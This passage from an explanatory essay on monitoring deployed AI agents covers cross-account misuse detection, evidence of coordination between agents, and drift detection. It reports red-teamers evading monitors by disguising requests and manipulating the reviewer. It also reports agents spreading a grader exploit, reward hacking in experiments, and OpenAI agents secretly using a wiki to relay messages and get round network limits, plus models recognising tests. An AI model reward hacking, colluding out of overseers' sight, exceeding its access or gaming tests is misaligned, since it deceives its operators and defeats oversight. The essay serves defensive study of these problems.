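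High recall is easier to achieve over campaigns than over conversations, because a monitor has several chances to catch each campaign. Suppose a campaign consists of ten conversations and counts as caught if the monitor flags any of them. A monitor that flagged 2.72% of conversations at random would then catch 1 − 0.9728¹⁰, or 24%, of campaigns. Both monitors did much better than that, but part of their recall may be due to chance. The table also reports recall over campaigns but false positives over conversations, so its two columns don't show what fraction of alarms are correct. Even at the lowest false positive rate, a monitor would flag 14,700 of every million benign conversations.

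The cross-account monitor also raised the alarm about 30% earlier. At a hundred to one, with the threshold that gave 85% recall, its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor at a setting that caught 68.3% of campaigns. An attacker can still do a lot of hacking in 25 steps. The researchers call the measure TTD₉₉, which suggests that it describes the slowest detections. If so, most alarms came sooner. An attack that needs only four requests could be over before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence.

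The researchers say the cross-account monitor's advantage persists but narrows as benign traffic becomes very large. The table doesn't show this narrowing clearly, since the monitor leads by around ten points at both ratios when false positive rates are similar. The table does show that the task gets harder. Reaching 85% recall took a false positive rate of 4.30% at a hundred to one, compared with about 3% or less at ten to one.

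A likely reason is that large clusters contain innocent requests that look suspicious. If one innocent request in 1,000 scores at least 0.5, a cluster of 200 usually contains none. A cluster of 20,000 contains about 20, so its five highest scores will add up to at least 2.5 even without an attack. The operator can keep clusters small by creating more of them, but this costs more and makes an attack more likely to be split between clusters.

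### Two months of attempts to evade it

The researchers then had six people try to get past the monitor. Over two months, these red-teamers made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. Unlike a typical outside attacker, they could see the monitor's suspicion scores and cluster assignments and reset its memory at any time. Their targets were exercises that a strong model could solve and weaker ones mostly couldn't, so an attacker had a reason to use the monitored model.

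The monitor had two weaknesses. An attacker could sometimes delay the review by disguising related requests so that the monitor assigned them to neighbouring clusters. Ambiguous examples could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor so that it considers a set of related clusters, removes duplicates and passes on only the most suspicious excerpts.

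The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which red-teamers tried to manipulate the reviewing model. It also caught all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation, though with so few sessions its true miss rate could still be about 10%. The red-teamers attacked successive versions of the monitor, so these rates may not describe the final version. The sessions also came from only six people, whose attempts probably resembled one another.

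The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, although the researchers had not designed it for them. People looking for a working jailbreak try many similar variants, often from new accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, more text raised the flagging rate at first, but the rate then levelled off. This difference seems to me the best evidence that reading across accounts adds information.

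An attacker who works hard to disguise the task, or who has a strong jailbreak, can still hide evidence and complete part of the task, and the researchers don't claim to have solved this problem.

### From the simulation to a real service

All these results come from simulated traffic, with a single model as the monitor. A different model might produce different suspicion scores and false alarms. The harmful tasks were cybersecurity exercises standing in for real misuse. Students and professionals solve such exercises legitimately, and a real campaign has goals, delays and mistakes that an exercise lacks. Fraud, propaganda or weapons research might split into pieces with even less in common.

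The share of harmful conversations, about 9% in the easier condition and 1% in the harder one, was also far higher than a provider should expect. Anthropic's internal monitor blocked one action in 47,000, which implies about 470 times as much benign activity for each harmful case as in the harder condition. This comparison is loose because Anthropic's figure concerns single actions by the company's own agents.

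A provider could lower the ratio of benign to harmful conversations by filtering the traffic first. Suppose there are 10,000 benign conversations for each harmful one, and a filter for cybersecurity topics removes 99% of the benign conversations but only 5% of the harmful ones. The ratio would fall to about 105 to one, close to what the researchers tested. But the filter would probably discard the hospital email and perhaps the login page, since neither is obviously about hacking. Filtering works best when the subject of an attack is clear from its individual pieces.

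The new monitor can work without information about which accounts belong together, but only if attacks leave a recognisable pattern. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten monitoring policies against attackers whose accounts the service could not link. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked more innocent requests than the researchers allowed.

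### What the provider has to keep and read

Clio's ordinary runs show that a provider can study its traffic without exposing much about individuals. A language model audited 5,000 conversations and found information that could identify a person or small group in about 10% of them. The share fell to about 1.5% after the conversations were summarised, and the model found no such information in the final cluster descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues concede that they can't give a formal privacy guarantee, because standard methods such as differential privacy, which adds calculated noise to statistics, are difficult to apply to rich text.

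Finding a split task means giving up much of that protection, because a monitor that connects accounts has to keep excerpts from suspicious conversations, record which session each came from, and show excerpts from several customers to one model.

The model will read some innocent customers' text, because a cluster groups people by the similarity of their requests, whether or not they know each other. A student working on a security exercise could share a cluster with a criminal attacking the same kind of program, and the criminal's requests would make the student's next question more likely to go to review. According to the monitor's own instructions, its policy can block legitimate defensive work and cause harm through false positives. Access controls like Anthropic's limit which employees see the results, but they don't prevent such mistakes.

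Some customers' conversations may be unavailable to the monitor. Anthropic, for example, excludes certain organisations from Clio because it has agreed not to retain their data. A provider could also delete everyone's excerpts after a few days. That would protect privacy better and perhaps prevent some false alarms from old, ambiguous examples, but if an attacker waited a week between requests, the monitor would have no excerpts from the earlier ones.

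## How can coordination between agents be told from mere similarity?

The cross-account monitor groups similar requests, but similarity doesn't show that the people or agents behind them have been in contact. This is a particular problem with copies of one model, because their shared weights, prompts and tools make them behave alike even without contact.

Suppose 200 coding agents at one company all start skipping the same slow test on the same afternoon. If an update made the test slower and each agent independently decided to skip it, the behaviour has a common cause. If one agent changed a shared settings file and the others followed its example, they imitated it through a shared environment. If one agent asked the others what to do and received an answer, they communicated directly.

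| | Common cause | Imitation through a shared environment | Direct communication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the behaviour begins | After a change in the task, prompt or tools | After an agent reads another's work | After a message, often with a reply |
| What the agents write or do | Whatever the model would produce by itself | A method or arbitrary detail from earlier work | Requests, answers, confirmations, division of labour |
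| What isolated copies do | The same | Mostly something else | Mostly something else |

A correlation between the agents' actions is consistent with all three explanations. Imitation and direct communication are both coordination, but the operator still needs to know which one occurred, because cleaning up a settings file won't stop agents that message each other.

### What an adoption curve can prove

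In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a study in which a way of cheating spread through a group of agents in under half an hour. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers asked 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The instructions forbade cheating, but only an automatic grader enforced the ban. The agents could post on a public board, message each other and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted solution.

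The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found a flaw in the grader. Others came across its false proofs in the library, worked out the trick and saved it in their notes. By 12:43, the grader had accepted solutions to all 34 remaining problems. About 9% of the agents cheated without hesitation, and 5% joined in after first refusing. Another 24% opposed the cheating, and 62% never noticed it.

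A plot of accepted solutions would have given only a modest warning. The rate rose from about 0.65 a minute in the first 57 minutes to 1.2 a minute in the last 28, which was suspicious mainly because the remaining problems were presumably harder and should have slowed honest work. The plot also wouldn't have shown how many agents had adopted the trick, since the 34 false solutions came from at most 14 or so agents and the curve levelled off because the problems ran out.

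A plot of the number of cheating agents would be more informative, but it still couldn't prove that they learned from each other. Let x be the share of agents that have adopted a trick. If each adopter passes it on at a rate β to agents that don't yet use it, then

dx/dt = βx(1 − x), so x(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the time at which half have adopted it. This is the S-shaped curve that people associate with contagion. Now suppose that the agents have no contact and each discovers the trick by itself after some delay. The expected share of adopters at time t is then F(t), the probability that a delay is no longer than t. If the delays follow a logistic distribution, F(t) is exactly the same curve. Any other adoption curve could also result from independent discoveries with a suitable distribution of delays.

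Timing can rule out some explanations if the investigator also knows who saw what. An agent that cheats before it could have seen another agent's cheat can't have copied it. In DeepMind's case, the best evidence of spread is what the agents read and wrote. One agent refused at first, but after it saw others cheat without consequence, it concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Neither The Next Web nor The Indian Express describes a comparison group without the library, so it's unclear how many agents would have found the flaw without it.

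Several agents also reported the cheating. One checked the library and privately warned three others. Another confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. Some staged a boycott or asked the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit. Their complaints went to a feedback address that nobody monitored during the run. A burst of complaints about the same flaw would have been a much clearer alarm than the solution rate. The Indian Express points out that the agents sent their warnings through the same channels that spread the exploit. An operator who closed those channels would therefore also lose the warnings.

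### Controlling what the agents see

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the comparison that a curve lacks. Vaid used programming problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating, and told the agents not to cheat. Vaid set the predictions and analysis in advance. Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna.

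When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The team instructions also contained a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to isolated agents, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, only 4 of 68 did. The agents in the first round therefore behaved alike mainly because they had all read the same sentence.

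Vaid then varied what the record contained. One accepted cheat in the record raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1. The groups differed only in the record, so seeing the cheat must have caused the increase. A monitor on a deployed system would observe only the 96% and could not tell that nearly half of the agents would have cheated anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these tests, so one model's susceptibility does not reliably predict another's.

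Agents also imitated the cheat without anyone recommending it. When they saw an unlabelled cheat in the record, 54 of 84 cheated. A chat message in which the cheater endorsed the method made almost no difference (53 of 84), whereas an honest agent's warning reduced the number to 18. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a detector that looked for copied text would have missed the imitation.

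The largest experiment shows how easily one can mistake a common cause for contagion. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' previous code. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those without one.

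But only six agents in each network, about 3% of the 191 that were free to choose, could see the planted cheater's code, so most of the 11% had probably not seen a cheat. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. Agents throughout the networks commonly saw others fail, and this may have started much of the cheating that then spread.

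Cheating also depended on the problem. Vaid ran some of the networks on a second problem, and none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating, even though each network contained a planted cheater. If the figures of 44% and 2% combine both problems, part of the difference comes from the problem rather than the neighbours.

### A permutation test on a small log

An investigator often has only a log and can't rerun events with different records. A permutation test can still help if the investigator shuffles the agents' names instead of whole transcripts.

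Suppose agents A and B each make eight edits to a shared page. The edits fall into eight close pairs, each with one edit by A and one by B less than a minute apart. Are the agents responding to each other?

The null model is that the names have nothing to do with the times. To test it, the analyst keeps the times fixed, shuffles the sixteen names among the edits, and counts the mixed pairs again. There are 12,870 ways to arrange the names, and they give the following results:

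| Mixed pairs | Arrangements | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2,240 | 17.4% |
| 4 | 6,720 | 52.2% |
| 6 | 3,584 | 27.8% |
| 8 | 256 | 2.0% |

Chance would produce eight mixed pairs only 2% of the time, so the p-value is 0.02. A real log has far too many arrangements to list, so the analyst draws perhaps 2,000 at random. If b of them are at least as extreme as the real data, the p-value is (b + 1)/2,001. The 1 added to both b and 2,000 counts the real arrangement.

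A p-value of 0.02 is evidence that the names and times are related, but not that A and B communicated. Both agents may have received a new question every hour and written their notes immediately. To allow for this, the analyst can shuffle names only among edits that follow the same question. Each question has one edit by A and one by B, so every shuffle again gives eight mixed pairs. The p-value becomes 1, and the same log no longer provides evidence of coordination.

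The test's ability to detect coordination also depends on the number of agents. If sixteen different agents had each made one edit, every pair of edits would be cross-agent in every shuffle, so the test could never detect coordination.

### The wiki that agents used as a message board

A real log of this kind became public in September 2026. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on DSEWiki, a German-language site that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. OpenAI later described the "wiki incident" as a case of misalignment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

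The agents were looking up facts on the web under time pressure. They usually received five questions, one at a time, and during the pause between questions they didn't know what the next one would be. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. On 24 May they began to post lists of useful links on the wiki, and on 16 June they began to message each other openly. Von Arx and colleagues call this collusion, meaning cooperation to gain an advantage in a way the developers did not intend.

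Some of the similarity between these agents surely had a common cause. Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026) reports that many of them were given the same questions that others had already answered. Two agents with the same question may search the same database and post the same figure without reading each other's work. They may also have chosen the same wiki without telling each other about it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggests that training could have built knowledge of the site into the model, so that new agents already knew where to look, though he makes clear that this is speculation.

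The timing and content of some posts are harder to explain without contact between agents. According to Mynavi News, agents given a repeated question could answer it at once. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that later agents used answers that earlier ones had posted. On 20 June, one agent posted a way round its network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it successfully.

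Shared mistakes are weaker evidence of coordination between copies of one model than between people. A teacher who finds the same strange wrong answer in two students' exams has good reason to suspect copying, but two copies of a model often make the same error independently. A shared detail that the model would be unlikely to produce twice, such as a random code or the invented name of a backup page, would be better evidence.

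Von Arx and colleagues could see what agents wrote on the wiki but not their reasoning, so they are cautious about motives. The log is also incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that activity was later found on other sites, dating from both before and after the period in the original account. Agents that seem independent on DSEWiki may therefore have read the same message elsewhere.

### How an analysis found coordination that it had built in

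The Nightingale account describes the coordination through examples. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) measures it across 13,692 revisions by 3,102 agents in the published data. The paper also reports its own errors, which fall into four groups.

The most serious error was a circular test. Murtuza looked at pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours, counted how many were by different agents, and shuffled the agents' names to estimate how many would occur by chance. All 2,286,667 pairs were cross-agent, and the p-value was about 0.0005. But the code had removed every same-agent pair before the test. Shuffling can't raise the cross-agent share above 100% and nearly always turns some pairs into same-agent ones, so the test was bound to find more cross-agent pairs in the real data than in the shuffled data. Murtuza noticed the error only because the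 number of cross-agent pairs equalled the total.

The same thing can happen in the example with A and B. Suppose only four of the eight pairs are mixed, which is ordinary because chance produces at least four mixed pairs 82% of the time. If the analyst discards the four same-agent pairs before shuffling all sixteen names, the remaining four pairs will all be mixed in only 8.7% of shuffles. With thousands of pairs, that figure falls practically to zero.

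Murtuza had also given each edit a single label, from the first rule it matched. One rule, called "coordination", matched any edit made within a day of a different agent's edit to the same page. It matched 62% of edits, so four rarer categories, including attempts to restore deleted pages, had a count of zero. The corrected version allows an edit to have several labels. The rule is also a poor measure of coordination, because two agents that never read each other's text can satisfy it.

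A third group of errors broke the links between data files. Page names had a prefix in one file but not in another, so none of the 5,217 recorded deletions matched a page with edits. After Murtuza fixed this, 3,969 matched. The code had also silently lost some timestamps. Before looking for restored pages, it had discarded agents with few edits, though these agents were especially likely to have restored one. Murtuza eventually found a field in the data that connected 62 edits by 53 agents to the deletions they reversed.

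The last error came from counting pairs of edits on pages that almost every visitor edits. If n edits fall within the same 24 hours, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a page with 100 edits produces 4,950 pairs while one with 10 produces 45. The front page had 2,327 revisions by 342 agents. Including it and seven similar pages increased the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, and the cross-agent share from 88.55% to 95.17%. Murtuza first excluded all eight pages from the whole analysis, but one of them was the page the agents and a volunteer moderator had fought hardest over. The final version therefore excludes the eight pages only from the pair test.

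### What the corrected test does and doesn't show

The corrected test covered 606 agents with at least five edits each. Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 were cross-agent, significantly fewer than shuffling produced. Edits by the same agent were therefore closer together than chance would predict. The direction of the effect was the same whether Murtuza required at least one, three, five or ten edits per agent.

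The two-sided p-value was 0.0009995 (2/2,001) in all four versions, the smallest value that 2,000 shuffles allow. The one-sided p-value in the circular test, 0.0004998 (1/2,001), was also the smallest possible. No shuffle was as extreme as the real data, but these p-values don't show how strong the effect was, or that it was equally strong in all four versions.

Murtuza warns that the test has limited power to detect coordination among so many agents. If all 606 agents had been equally active, shuffling the names would make about 99.85% of pairs cross-agent. Coordination could then raise the cross-agent share by at most 0.15 percentage points, while ordinary editing can lower it a lot. Suppose an agent saves a page five times in ten minutes and another agent then replies. The five saves form ten same-agent pairs, and the reply adds only five cross-agent pairs. The page would count as evidence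 of same-agent clustering even though another agent replied.

Another difficulty is that the data identify agents by the names they posted under, and copies of one model may well choose the same name. About half of the accounts used names that referred to OpenAI. If two instances both posted as "OpenAIResearcher", an exchange between them would look like one agent editing its own page.

A better null model would preserve each agent's editing sessions. For example, an analyst could move whole sessions to other times of day and check whether replies still followed so closely. Murtuza suggests the quadratic assignment procedure, a permutation method from research on social networks. It shuffles names across the table of who is connected to whom, so that all of an agent's connections move together.

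The text of the posts is much more informative than the pair counts. Murtuza first searched for communication using general words such as "message" and "reply", and found 33 revisions. After reading a sample of posts, Murtuza added the agents' own vocabulary, including "relay", "cohort", "timer" and sign-offs with a name, and the number rose to 4,320, or 31.6% of all revisions. All 132 of these that were checked contained at least one of the more reliable terms. This confirms that the posts used the language of relaying, but not that another agent read or used them. The share of successful relays could therefore be much lower than 31.6%, while the share of attempts would be higher if other posts tried to relay information in different words.

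Timing is also weak evidence for the effect of the moderator's deletions. Pages had on average 0.6 fewer revisions in the week after a deletion than in the week before (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷), which Murtuza interprets as a sign that deletion suppressed activity. But the surge in messages began on 16 June, and the agents stopped abruptly on 22 June, probably because OpenAI intervened. For a page that the moderator deleted on 20 June, about five of the following seven days fell after the stop, so activity would probably have declined even if the deletion had no effect.

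### Screens for cartels

Competition authorities have long had to decide whether firms that behave alike have agreed to do so. Three petrol stations might raise their prices on the same morning because wholesale fuel became more expensive, because each copied its neighbour's price, or because the owners agreed to. Their prices could be identical in all three cases.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews how authorities look for collusion. Statistical screens flag prices that vary unusually little, competitors who seem to take turns winning contracts, or power companies that withhold capacity together. In public procurement, researchers have trained classifiers on known cartel cases, and some of these classifiers also worked in other countries. Other screens can detect a cartel that includes only some of the bidders.

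The screens can also flag firms that align their prices tacitly, by watching and matching each other without any direct communication. The effect on customers may be the same, but competition law generally requires more than parallel prices to prove an agreement. Authorities therefore use a screen to decide whom to audit, and look for other evidence before they punish anyone. In the European truck cartel, that evidence came from a member, the manufacturer MAN, which revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros.

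Software can align its behaviour in the same way. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Calvano and others in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although nobody had programmed them to collude and they could not send each other messages. Searching such programs' logs for secret messages would find nothing, and blocking communication between them would not lower prices.

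Idowu and colleagues also point out that harmful collusion can be hard to distinguish from useful cooperation. Cartel screens are based on the assumption that competitors should decide independently. That assumption doesn't hold for a main agent and its subagents, so an unusual correlation between them may only mean that they are doing their job. The operator has to record which instances are allowed to communicate, and about what, before using a statistic to identify unauthorized contact.

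Operators can often run experiments on their own agents, which gives them an advantage over competition authorities. The company whose 200 coding agents skip a test could give a random half of them private, clean copies of the settings file. If both halves keep skipping the test, a common cause is the likely explanation. If only the half with the shared file keeps skipping it, the agents are probably influencing each other through that file, and the company can read it to see whether it contains an example or a conversation.

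## How can drift be noticed when every agent drifts together?

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's release, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that developed subtly, with no failed test or sudden jump in a training metric to reveal its cause. A single goblin in an answer was harmless, and comparing instances of the same model would have shown nothing unusual because they had all acquired the habit.

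Goblins hardly matter, but a preference for selling the more expensive insurance policy could spread in the same way.

### Where shared drift comes from

| What changes | When drift appears | How to isolate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | At one release, or over several | Give the same tasks to the old and new versions |
| Prompts, tools or settings | When the change reaches each group of users | Restore the old configuration for some instances |
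| The tasks | With news, seasons or new customers | Compare only tasks of the same kind |
| The agents' own memory | As each instance gets older | Compare new instances with long-running ones |
| What other agents have written | After agents read it | Give some instances clean copies of shared files |

eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* explains that the goblins came from the model, because OpenAI had rewarded creature metaphors while training a "nerdy" personality. Later training can spread such a habit, especially when a model's answers are used to train its successors.

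Changes in settings and prompts caused six weeks of complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026. The model's weights had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. From 26 March, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful. Willison (2026) singled out this bug. On 16 April, a new instruction to be less wordy made the model's code worse.

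Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March, but at first they were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so an overall average is a poor signal. If a change moves a tenth of instances by 0.3 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.03 standard deviations. Separate charts for each part would be more sensitive but would produce more false alarms.

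Memory can change an agent without any update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices. It points out that an agent that retains information is a different system from one week to the next, so test results go out of date even if nobody announces a change. Agents also learn from each other, as Vaid's agents did when they copied a cheat from a shared record.

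### Why other agents and recent weeks are poor baselines

When all agents drift in the same way, the differences between them stay the same, so the detector has to compare the population with its past. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of methods for changing data, distinguishes fixed baselines, growing ones that add new data, and sliding ones that keep only the most recent data. The choice of baseline matters a great deal when change is slow.

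Suppose the population's weekly average rises by 0.02 of its own standard deviation each week. After a year, it has risen by 1.04 standard deviations. Comparison with a frozen baseline from before the drift shows the whole rise. Comparison with a growing baseline that started when the drift did shows about half. A sliding baseline of the previous 12 weeks is on average 6.5 weeks old, so the difference stays at 6.5 × 0.02 = 0.13 standard deviations, however many years the drift continues.

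After a sudden change, a sliding baseline shows the full difference at first and none after 12 weeks. Continually updated averages have a similar weakness. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) shows that a chart of directions that keeps updating its average direction eventually appears normal again after a change.

### Adding up small deviations

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954 to detect small, lasting changes. Let x be this period's population average, minus the baseline mean and divided by the baseline standard deviation of such averages. The chart keeps a running sum S:

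new S = max(0, old S + x − k).

The allowance k is the excess the analyst ignores each period. The sum starts at zero, and an alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.25 and readings of 0.9, −0.7, 1.1 and 0.2, the sum goes to 0.65, back to 0 (because 0.65 − 0.7 − 0.25 is negative), then to 0.85 and 0.80. A second sum, with the signs of the readings reversed, detects falls.

Before any shift, x averages zero, so the allowance k keeps pulling the sum back down. After a shift larger than k, the sum tends to climb. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, writes that the best k is half the shift one wants to detect, which is 0.25 for a shift of 0.5 standard deviations.

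How long does an alarm take with h = 8? The sum gains 0.25 a period on average, so a steady climb would take 32 periods. A better estimate is Siegmund's approximation, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) gives as

average time to alarm = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²),

where Δ is the shift minus k, and b = h + 1.166. After the shift, Δ = 0.25 and b = 9.166, so the delay is (0.01 + 4.58 − 1)/0.125, or about 29 periods. Without a shift, Δ = −0.25, and the same formula gives (97.8 − 4.58 − 1)/0.125, or one false alarm in about 740 periods.

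A control chart that raises an alarm whenever a single reading exceeds three standard deviations also gives a false alarm about once every 740 periods. It would take 161 periods on average to detect this shift.

The average can shift by 0.5 of its standard deviation when each agent shifts by much less than 0.5 of its own. If agents' scores correlate at 0.05, the standard deviation of a very large population's average is about 0.22 times that of a single agent, so each agent needs to move by only 0.11 standard deviations. The insurance agents each moved by about a third of a standard deviation, which would raise the average by about 1.5 of its standard deviations and trigger an alarm in about seven weeks.

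### Quiet charts and slow alarms

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. With k = 0.25 and a shift of 0.5, Siegmund's formula gives:

| Threshold h | Average delay (periods) | Average time between false alarms (periods) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 13 | 77 |
| 6 | 21 | 251 |
| 8 | 29 | 738 |
| 10 | 37 | 2,074 |
| 12 | 45 | 5,721 |

Each increase of 2 in the threshold adds eight periods of delay and roughly triples the time between false alarms. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) derives that, in general, the time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only linearly. It credits Moustakides (1986) with proving that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay for a given false alarm rate. His proof assumes that the distributions before and after the change are known exactly, which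 nobody can claim for AI agents.

With weekly data, a delay of 29 periods is more than six months. Daily data have shorter periods, but each day contains fewer conversations, so the same change is usually a smaller number of standard deviations and takes more periods to detect.

An average delay can also hide missed changes. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models, raised a CUSUM threshold from 4 to 8 standard deviations in a small validation set. The average delay rose from 1.25 to 5.25 time windows, but this average covered only the four of six runs in which the chart detected the change.

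The formula assumes a sudden shift, but the drift in the example is slow. The weekly excess over a frozen baseline passes the allowance of 0.25 after about 13 weeks, and the sum reaches 8 after about 41 weeks, ignoring random variation. With the sliding baseline, the excess stays at 0.13 and never passes the allowance. Random variation would still trigger an alarm about once in 200 weeks, but by then the agents would have drifted by four standard deviations.

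Errors in the baseline also affect false alarms and detection delay. An average over 52 normal weeks has a standard error of 0.14. If the estimate is too low by that much, false alarms come about every 190 weeks instead of every 738. If it is too high by the same amount, the delay in detecting a shift of 0.5 rises from 29 weeks to 47. *CUSUM ARL* (2019) argues that "self-starting" charts, which keep refining their estimates as data arrive, solve this problem. But its argument concerns false alarms when nothing has changed. Under slow drift, such a chart has the same weakness as any growing baseline.

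### What each remedy costs

A frozen reference period is the easiest remedy, but it goes out of date, so every legitimate update can cause an alarm that continues until someone resets the baseline. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a strict procedure for financial institutions. When the underlying model changes, the institution suspends the agent, discards the baseline and builds a new one from fresh validation runs. People must check at least 10% of the reasoning records in the new baseline.

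Resetting the baseline with each new model version prevents comparisons with an obsolete model, but a habit that grows from one version to the next, as the goblins did, would become part of the baseline at every reset. The operator could also keep the oldest baseline and compare each new one with it.

Adjusting for the task mix prevents another kind of false alarm. Suppose the insurance agents recommend the expensive policy to 30% of families and 10% of single people, and their customers are split evenly between the two groups. The overall rate is 20%. If families become 60% of customers, the rate rises to 22%, even though no agent has changed how it treats either group.

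Hospitals have the same problem when they monitor surgeons. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* explains that an ordinary CUSUM may signal when the mix of patients changes, even if the surgeon's performance hasn't. Steiner and others therefore developed a chart that adjusts for each patient's risk before the operation. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend this chart for monitoring surgeons and warn that combining results over longer periods can delay detection.

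The adjustment requires reliable expected rates for each kind of task, from a time when the agents behaved normally. It can also hide misbehaviour if the agents help define the tasks. For example, if they start recording more single customers as families, the expected rate rises along with their sales.

Running an older model version alongside the new one removes the effect of news and seasons without the operator having to list them. The operator assigns similar tasks to the two versions at random and compares their averages. For example, there might be 1,000 instances of each version, a correlation of 0.05 between instances, and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in the new version. If the correlation comes entirely from conditions that affect both versions equally, the shift is 6.9 standard errors in this comparison, but only 1.3 when the new instances are compared with the past.

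Keeping an older model in service for comparison means that some customers get that model, and the operator has to pay to run it. A company that rents a model may be unable to do this once the provider withdraws the old version. The comparison also shows only how the versions differ, so if both read the same corrupted memory, they may drift together while the difference between them stays close to zero.

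### Repeating the same test

Fixed test tasks keep the task mix constant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to find out what such a test can detect. The test had 30 questions about whether a model seeks more resources or power than it needs, 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests. Kaplan asked each of the 60 questions in six wordings, and another model classified the answers.

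Kaplan asked every model every question twice to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. On the self-interest questions, the difference between the two rounds was statistically significant for 2 of 40 model configurations, the number expected by chance at the 5% level. The smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time was about 3 percentage points for a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Detecting drifts half as large would take four times as many questions.

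Kaplan then created drift by training two small open-weight models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on gave the aligned answer to the self-interest questions only 1.2 points less often than a version trained on good advice alone. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. An operator who tests only with reasoning on could miss most of this drift and then expose it by reducing reasoning to save time. Anthropic made such a reduction on 4 March, though there is no evidence that it exposed hidden drift. It is unknown whether reasoning hides as much drift in larger models.

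The test conditions also have to stay the same. The unmodified model's results differed by up to about 3 points between servers, which is as large as the smallest drift the test could detect. Kaplan therefore ran the unmodified model as a control in every session.

A repeated test still covers only what its designers thought to ask. A fresh copy of an agent also lacks the memory that deployed copies have built up, so the operator should test long-running agents using copies that include that memory.

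### When agents recognise the test

An agent that recognises a test may behave there as it used to, even though its behaviour elsewhere has changed. If real behaviour has drifted by 10 points, but agents recognise 80% of the test tasks and show no drift on those, the test will show a drift of only 2 points. Detecting a drift a fifth as large takes 25 times as many tasks.

Repeating the tasks makes this worse, because old tasks can end up in training data or in an agent's memory. If recognition rises from 50% to 75% while the real drift grows from 5 points to 10, the measured drift stays at 2.5 points.

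Kaplan's questions looked like tests. Two language models gave them an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how test-like they seemed. Among the self-interest questions, answers to the more test-like ones drifted no less than answers to the others. This is mildly reassuring, but it can't show how the models would behave in situations that don't look like tests at all. The evidence from other work is mixed. Kaplan's review describes an experiment in which Hua and others trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. It also reports that Knecht and others found that models which mention being tested mostly behave the same.

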